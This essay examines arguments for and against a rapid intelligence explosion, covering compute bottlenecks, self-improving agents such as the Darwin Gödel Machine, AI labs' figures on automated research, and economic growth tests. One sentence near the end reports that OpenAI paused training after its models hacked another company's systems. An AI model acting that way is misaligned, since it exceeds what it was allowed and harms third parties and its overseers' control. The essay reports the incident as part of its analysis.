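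But the slow part of the work may shrink. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that are all necessary, some of which only people can do at first. Using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people's share starts at 10 percent, it falls to 4 percent after one doubling and 1.6 percent after two. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 62 times.

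For growth to keep accelerating in this model, automated researchers must also need less computing power to run, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which reflects the spread of published estimates and is not a probability. The computing power needed to run the researchers was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. However, the model includes only the computers that run automated researchers, not those that run experiments and train new models, which many critics expect to be the real bottleneck.

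### Thinkism

Kelly thinks believers in the singularity confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours, it works out how proteins fold and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears, and he calls the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism".

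His main examples come from biology and physics. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. That requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

Kelly (2017) argues that simulating a cell would not remove the need for slow experiments, because a simulation can run faster than the real cell only if it leaves something out. Scientists then have to check whether the omission mattered, and they can do that only at the speed of the real cell. Kelly accepts that simulations help researchers choose the most promising experiments.

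The protein step in the scenario is a good test of his argument, because AI has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes a structure that might take a laboratory months to determine. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over half a century, so thinking alone was not enough. But it got much more out of those data than people had. Kelly's claim that smarter physicists would learn nothing without a new collider therefore seems too strong, since existing data may contain answers nobody has noticed.

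How much thinking can achieve also depends on the subject. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and AI has made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics. Drug researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better or worse. AI research is in between, because its experiments run on computers, and more or faster chips can speed them up. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that a superintelligence would cure aging within weeks than against an intelligence explosion, which could take place largely inside data centers.

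### What AI research has to wait for

Work done entirely inside a data center can also face bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the possible ones. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments.

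Automated researchers also run on chips, so they compete for computing power with the experiments they are supposed to design. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Making it grow much faster would require more mines, chip factories, specialized equipment and power stations. Thorstad thinks people may well speed up this work, but he finds it implausible that all of it could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and residents may oppose the data centers that use its chips. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

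Data could also run short. Some researchers argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, for example from removing bad text before training. A company can get that gain only once. But AI systems could help produce new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and better algorithms can learn more from the same text. Data therefore seems less certain to be a bottleneck than chips.

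### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The dispute about whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion is largely about whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can, much as enough people with shovels can do the work of an excavator, millions of automated researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same computers. If it can't, most of them would have nothing useful to do, like extra drivers when there is only one bus.

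Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With computing power C and labor L equally important, the standard formula is

research output = [½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If σ is above 1, computing power and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can raise output to any level. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a ceiling no matter how much labor is added. Starting from equal amounts of each, unlimited labor can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0 they are strict complements, and output depends only on whichever is scarcer.

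| σ | Maximum speedup from unlimited labor on fixed computers |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

(At σ = 1 the formula takes a different form, but the result in the table still holds.)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. These figures are an unreliable guide to AI research because they come from settings in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated researchers could multiply the amount of labor by thousands or millions. They also account for extra workers but not for smarter or faster ones.

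### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, average wages, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research.

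Whitfill and Wu examined how companies responded as computing got cheaper relative to staff. When wages double relative to the price of computing, computing and staff are substitutes if companies more than double their computing per employee, and complements if they increase it by less. Whitfill and Wu found that computing per employee rose about sixfold for each doubling, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. On this estimate, computing power would not be a bottleneck.

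They then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models more than they need raw computing power, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. They measured how many such experiments a company could run by dividing its research computing by the computing it used to train its models. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, the value for strict complements.

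The estimates point in opposite directions because one uses the price of raw computing, which fell, while the other uses the price of a large experiment, which rose. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on staff. When buyers spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it to replace something else, so the first estimate implies that computing was replacing staff. But leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment nearly as large as those models rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share on such experiments, so they evidently found them hard to do without.

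If the estimate for large experiments is right, an explosion with fixed computing power would happen only if new ideas became easier to find as research advanced. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the evidence of falling research productivity supports their view.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one-third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data can't show what companies do when that number changes. The problem with the estimate for raw computing is that companies may have bought more computing per employee because larger models worked better, not because computing had become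 cheap. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

They also write that alternative calculations gave qualitatively similar results. That is true of the estimates for large experiments, which all stayed near or below zero. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate for raw computing fell below the threshold, to 0.89.

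### What later work adds

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called those findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

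Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole loop without knowing σ. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. By their figures, doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI software, and doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

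The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high. Even if it is right, the gain for research as a whole was less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. So the loop was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration over that period. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising.

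### Fast minds and many copies

A proponent can answer that automated researchers would think so fast and be so numerous that a few delays wouldn't matter. In the extreme case, Chalmers imagines a being that completes five years of the Manhattan Project in one second. By Amdahl's law, everything in the project except the thinking would then have to take less than one second in total.

Yudkowsky made the more modest guess that researchers who think a thousand times faster would speed up research fiftyfold. That would require waiting for computers to take up only about 2 percent of research time now, which looks optimistic. In an online comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research computing in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. A company that spends more on experiments than on researchers probably depends on experiments for more than 2 percent of its progress, although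 spending is not the same as waiting time.

Many copies of an AI can help with work that can be divided, such as writing code, reading papers and checking results. They don't make a training run finish sooner, and every copy needs chips. The replies based on speed and population therefore depend on σ. If σ is 0.91, faster and more numerous AIs could make research a thousand times faster before reaching the ceiling, but if it is 0.5, they could only double its speed.

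### Smaller experiments and better algorithms

Forethought argues more convincingly that AI research needs experiments rather than computing power as such, and that each experiment can use less of it. Abundant automated researchers could design each test more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. If a model a thousandth of the size of the leading one is informative enough, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that a fixed reduction in the computing power each experiment needs doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit once, and growth then slows at the higher level unless researchers keep finding further reductions.

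Better algorithms could provide those savings. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same computers. The parameter σ describes what extra labor can do at one moment, but *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that even if adding researchers hardly helps this month, the ideas they find can make the same computers more productive next month.

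A critic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models count, and that these models keep growing. Forethought replies that such a bottleneck should already have slowed progress in algorithms. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer large experiments, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is the best evidence against treating researchers and experiments as strict complements, because in that case no number of additional researchers could have made up for the missing experiments.

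More recent findings support the critic's case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. Small experiments could easily miss such innovations, and a company whose computing power had stopped growing would benefit less from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have looked for methods that suit enormous models because they expected to build such models, and might have found different methods if their computing power had been fixed.

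Forethought concludes that computing power probably wouldn't block an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well block one later. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI software becomes at least 100,000 times more efficient at training within a year without more hardware. It admits that its belief in a high ceiling rests largely on judgment, informed in part by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

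### How high the physical limits are

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later the brain research company Numenta, objected that computers have physical limits. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, he imagined a computer that could design computers that were faster than itself. He thought it would speed up progress for a while, but because computers can only get so large and so fast, progress would end at the same point, a little sooner. Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, but he did not expect runaway growth.

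Thorstad adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them into the same area produces more heat than the chip can easily shed. He concludes that growth will slow while engineers look for ways around such obstacles, and perhaps afterward too.

Proponents reply that the laws of physics allow machines far more powerful than the brain. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. In theory, a machine running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, or 350,000 bits for every calculation that Kurzweil estimates the brain performs. A data center can also use millions of times as much power as a brain, and its signals travel more than a million times as fast as nerve impulses.

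This reply answers Hawkins's argument better than Thorstad's. If the limit is that far above the brain, people could be heading for superintelligence anyway, and arriving "a little sooner" could mean decades sooner. But a high limit doesn't show how quickly anyone can approach it. Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and engineers would still have to invent more efficient ones and build factories to make them.

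### If labor and computing power are strict complements

If AI research needs labor and computing power in fixed proportions, the speed and population replies fail completely. Once the existing researchers keep every computer busy, another billion fast minds add nothing. Choosing experiments more carefully also fails, insofar as it means replacing some tests with more thinking, because fixed proportions rule out that substitution.

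Algorithms that save computing power can still speed up research when chips are scarce, because they get more research out of each chip instead of replacing chips with labor. But they help only if researchers can keep learning from models that don't grow along with the leading ones. If every useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, a company can run no more of them than before, because better algorithms make the experiments and the leading model more powerful by the same factor.

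The remaining option is to build more computers. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the supply of AI computing power would rise a thousandfold in about six years. Strict complementarity would therefore rule out an explosion within months on a fixed number of computers, but it would allow very fast progress over the decades Chalmers considers if companies could keep finding the money, electricity and building sites. If they could not, the shortage would be what Chalmers calls a situational defeater. His argument would still be valid, but superintelligence might not arrive on his timescale.

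## What AI's own share of AI research shows

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so people can partly test these arguments against events. That was not possible in 2016, when Walsh wrote that "the deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves". His statement is no longer true, but his conclusion could still be right, because AI systems can contribute to research without making it much faster, or make it faster without causing it to keep accelerating.

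### AlphaEvolve's 1 percent

Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one of the first clear cases of AI contributing to AI research. AlphaEvolve is a system that searches for better programs. Google's Gemini models write variations on a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones go back to the models as material for the next round. Google used the system to speed up the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which takes up part of Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the tables into blocks, which made the operation 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

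Those two figures imply that the operation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve's developers called such gains moderate and said each turn of the loop takes months. If the system cut training time by another 1 percent every four months, halving it would take 69 rounds, or 23 years.

AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power by scheduling jobs better, and it made FlashAttention, a standard routine in language models, up to 32.5 percent faster. But faster multiplication gives the same answers, so it made Gemini slightly cheaper without making it more intelligent. Walsh was writing about learning algorithms, so on a strict reading this case doesn't contradict him.

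Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it also found better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data. That work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far bigger than Gemini's 1 percent, perhaps because Google's experts had already tuned Gemini's training by hand and left less to find. If so, the difference fits Thorstad's comparison of research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the first 1 percent led to further gains.

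### A program that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a program that edits its own code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its code only when it can prove the change will help. Nobody can find such proofs in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

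The system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent examines the records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes that feature into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and the system picks the next agent to modify from that archive, favoring agents that score well and have produced few new versions.

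After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs. The first agent had solved 20 percent. In a separate run on another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Some evidence suggests that these gains compounded. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. Progress lasted longer when improved agents made the modifications, as Good's loop requires. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 percent and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

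But the agents never changed the language model that produces most of their reasoning. They improved the tools and procedures around it, for example by viewing a few lines of a file at a time, or by making several attempts and choosing the best. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a bare agent. The best resulting agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, and worse than the best commercial ones. Much of the gain therefore came from catching up with what human engineers already knew how to do. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. They had also fixed the rules for choosing parent agents, so the program could not improve its own search method.

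Later systems have loosened some of these limits. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem. Better tools can improve an agent somewhat, but a long series of large gains would probably require better models too. Testing changes to a model means training models, which takes a lot of computing power, so the strongest evidence has to come from the companies that can do this.

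### Share, speed and growth

Company figures are easy to misread because they measure three different things: the share of the work that AI does, how much faster research goes than it would without AI, and how quickly the resulting AI systems improve. The most impressive figures are usually about the share of the work, but an intelligence explosion is a claim about how quickly AI systems improve.

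Suppose a project takes 100 hours. Researchers spend 30 writing code, 30 planning and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for experiments. AI then starts writing 95 percent of the code. People still have to explain what they want and check what they get, so the coding takes 15 hours instead of 30. The project now takes 85 hours, which makes research about 18 percent faster.

Suppose also that half of the company's progress comes from research and half from buying more chips. Capability then grows about 9 percent faster, doubling in five and a half months instead of six. If new ideas have meanwhile become 18 percent harder to find, that gain disappears, and capability grows only as fast as it did when AI wrote none of the code, though AI now writes 95 percent of it.

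### What the companies report

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

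Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

A rise from 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is remarkable, but it is weak evidence of how much faster research has become. Suppose the tasks that Claude now leads once took 26 percent of everyone's time and now take none. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast if nothing else had changed. Other work has probably become faster too, since AI collaborates on most of it. A share also can't exceed 100 percent, so it has to level off whether or not research keeps accelerating.

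The 26 percent figure is rough. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave investors larger numbers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a large set of changes. Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, so the figures also serve as advertising.

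A less quoted part of the filing is more relevant to Walsh's objection. In it, Anthropic says that each Claude helps build the next, and that this loop has improved its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. If Claude contributed substantially to those advances, AI has begun to improve the way AI learns. But the statement is too general to show how strong the loop is.

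Other companies have published less. Google has said that AI generates 75 percent of its code, according to *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026). OpenAI's July 2026 figure is a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding. This measures what the company puts into research, not how much research it produces.

### From lines of code to faster research

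Working out a research speed from an amount of code requires a model. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, offers a simple one, though some colleagues there disagree with it. It assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. If they now produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of

M^0.5.

The square root appears because the other half of the job has not sped up. Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

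speed-up of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

The table shows the results of applying both formulas to Anthropic's figures, with computing power held constant. Kwa uses the first three amounts of code, and the last comes from the filing.

| Period | Code per person, compared with the years before AI agents | Implied output per researcher | Implied speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
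| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Summer 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

Anthropic's judgment is closer to the third row than to the fourth. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The dates and definitions don't match exactly, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that code is becoming a worse measure of research as it gets easier to produce.

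Kwa writes that this could happen because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and because people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa still thinks that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in a post that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

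The amount of AI in use is another poor guide to the speed of research. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, several times the number of employees. According to figures in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of the company's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September, or about eight doublings. If research was still less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, each doubling had raised its speed by less than 9 percent on average. This calculation is crude because some of that use was outside research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that thousands of AI agents are as good as thousands of additional researchers.

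### What developers believed and what happened

A METR trial from early 2025 gives a strong reason not to rely on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Kwa recalls that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent on average. The ten developers who completed both kinds of task wrote more code when they could use AI, probably between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much, so counting lines would also have wrongly suggested a gain.

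The measured slowdown is out of date because AI has improved enormously since then. Some of the developers also had little practice with it. When METR later wanted to repeat the measurement, developers had become too reluctant to work without AI for a randomized trial. Respondents to a METR survey estimated their own gain at about twofold. The developers' reluctance suggests that AI helps them, but the twofold figure comes from the same kind of self-report that was wrong in 2025.

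For this reason among others, METR (2026) rejected a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about research automation in its February 2026 risk report. METR also criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. So it is only weakly reassuring that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area.

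### What would mark an explosion

AI capability has been growing faster, and the doubling time of METR's time horizon has shrunk in recent years. An intelligence explosion would shorten doubling times, but a company can also shorten them by buying more chips and hiring more people.

Suppose two companies' AI systems both take eight months to double in ability, then six, then four and a half. The first company has kept the same researchers and chips throughout, while the second has tripled its chips every year. Only the first company's trend shows AI speeding up AI development, because the second's doubling times might start to lengthen if it stopped buying chips.

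The leading companies resemble the second one. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. By Greenblatt's formula, this raises the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.7-fold in two years, which is more than the 1.8-fold gain from AI that the same formula gives for the spring of 2026. AI may still have caused part of the acceleration, but nobody can tell from the graph how much.

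To identify an explosion, researchers would have to see doubling times keep shrinking over several doublings while staff and computing power stayed constant. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes fairly close to this test because its language model never changed, but its scores can't rise above 100 percent and its run was short. Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct estimate for a whole company, and judged that Anthropic's loop was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

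How much AI speeds up AI research today is a poor guide to how much it will when it can do nearly all of the work. By Amdahl's law, most of the gain comes when the last parts of the work are automated, so a proponent of the singularity would expect modest speed-ups until then. The work that people still do is therefore a better guide to future speed-ups than AI's overall share.

AI is doing some of that work too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to investigate, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human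 researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This is evidence against the view that machines cannot acquire research judgment, although choosing the next step in a project that someone else has started is easier than choosing the project.

People may also decide to slow the loop down. Chalmers considered such motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development but disagree about how to achieve it. A deliberate slowdown would not show that returns to AI research had diminished, and if higher spending speeds up progress, that does not show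 that AI caused the acceleration.

Outsiders have little chance of separating these causes themselves. The closest thing to an independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could explain much of it in more than one way, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

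## Whether capable machines would transform the economy quickly

Even if runaway AI research produced machines far more capable than people, they would cause the break in history that proponents expect only if they changed the world outside the laboratory. Economists measure part of that change by growth in output. At 3 percent a year, which is good growth for a rich country, output doubles in about 23 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when world output rises by 30 percent in a year, a rate at which it doubles in under three years.

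### Ever shorter doubling times

Annual growth of 3 percent would have sounded as absurd to a medieval farmer as 30 percent does today. Robin Hanson, the economist who had found Chalmers's conclusion too weak, based a forecast on such past jumps in growth. In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, he divided the human past into long periods of fairly steady growth. The economy of hunter-gatherers doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Farming therefore sped up growth nearly 300-fold, and industry another 60-fold. A third jump of similar size would leave the economy doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines able to replace people at most jobs.

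Two past jumps in growth are very little evidence for a third, and there are no economic records from hunter-gatherer times. One contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that past acceleration may have come from population growth. More food fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. That loop stopped once richer families began to have fewer children, which is also why the 1960 forecast of an infinite population was wrong.

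Hanson's own economic model also implies much slower growth than his historical pattern does. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe the model, machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and later do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, so the economy doubles every two years rather than every few weeks.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that any such acceleration had begun. He started by observing that cheap computing doesn't by itself make an economy grow. People need food as well as information, and factories also need workers, energy and materials.

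The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose an economy produces only information, which gets rapidly cheaper, and handicrafts, which don't. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on information, and the whole economy comes to grow as fast as the information sector. Nordhaus calls this "cost euphoria". If the elasticity is below 1, people spend a growing share on handicrafts, growth falls toward the handicrafts rate, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

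Production works in a similar way. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 percent a year, even as labor's share of income falls toward zero.

From these models he derived seven signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in US data.

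| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a larger share on goods that get cheaper | Slightly the opposite between 1929 and 2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting downward | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
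| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a rising rate | A fall of 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5 percent from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information makes up a rising share of capital | From under 5 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s and 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

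(Productivity here means output per unit of labor and capital combined.)

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reaches once capital receives about 80 percent of income. Extending the trend since 2000, he found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach the same level.

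Some people in Silicon Valley objected that official figures miss the value of free apps and websites. Nordhaus answered that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, so most of its benefits would show up in what those businesses produced. For consumers, he valued the time they spent online and estimated that the missing benefits had lowered measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, which is far too little to hide the rapid growth expected from a singularity.

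In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson thought the tests set a good standard and asked whether anyone could build a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. He also noted that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital below 1, which is further evidence against the model.

Nordhaus's tests have a limitation that matters more now than it did in 2015. His simulation holds the elasticity fixed, and his data show how well past computers replaced people. A machine that can do jobs no earlier computer could do would raise the elasticity, and the old trends would give little warning of this. His results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way by about 2013, but weak evidence of how fast one could start. Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and suggested that people keep running the tests.

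### The inventions that happen only once

Another economist, Robert Gordon, expected growth to slow. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he pointed out that output per hour in the United States had grown by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 but by only 1.4 percent from 1972 to 1996. Computers and the internet raised growth to 2.5 percent for just eight years, after which it fell to 1.3 percent.

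Gordon argued that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric light, the internal combustion engine and running water, brought gains that a country can make only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet by 1958 and hasn't become faster since. He asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented after 2002 or their running water and indoor toilets. He also expected an aging population, stalled progress in education and rising inequality to slow growth.

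His comparison is persuasive for the computers of 2012, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that could do research or replace workers across the economy, because he was judging the inventions he could already see. His point that some gains happen only once still applies, since a company can automate its accounts department only once. That would limit how long a burst of growth could last, though a large enough burst would still be a break in history.

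### AI as normal technology

Gordon doubted the inventions, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing. They still expect its effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

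Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people tend to treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, new habits and differently organized companies. Each has its own speed limit, so the other three can stay almost as slow as before when invention speeds up. They say their argument would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast.

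Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who only installed electric power gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Many companies had to experiment a lot to find out what worked.

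Turning methods into products can be slow too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but the process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

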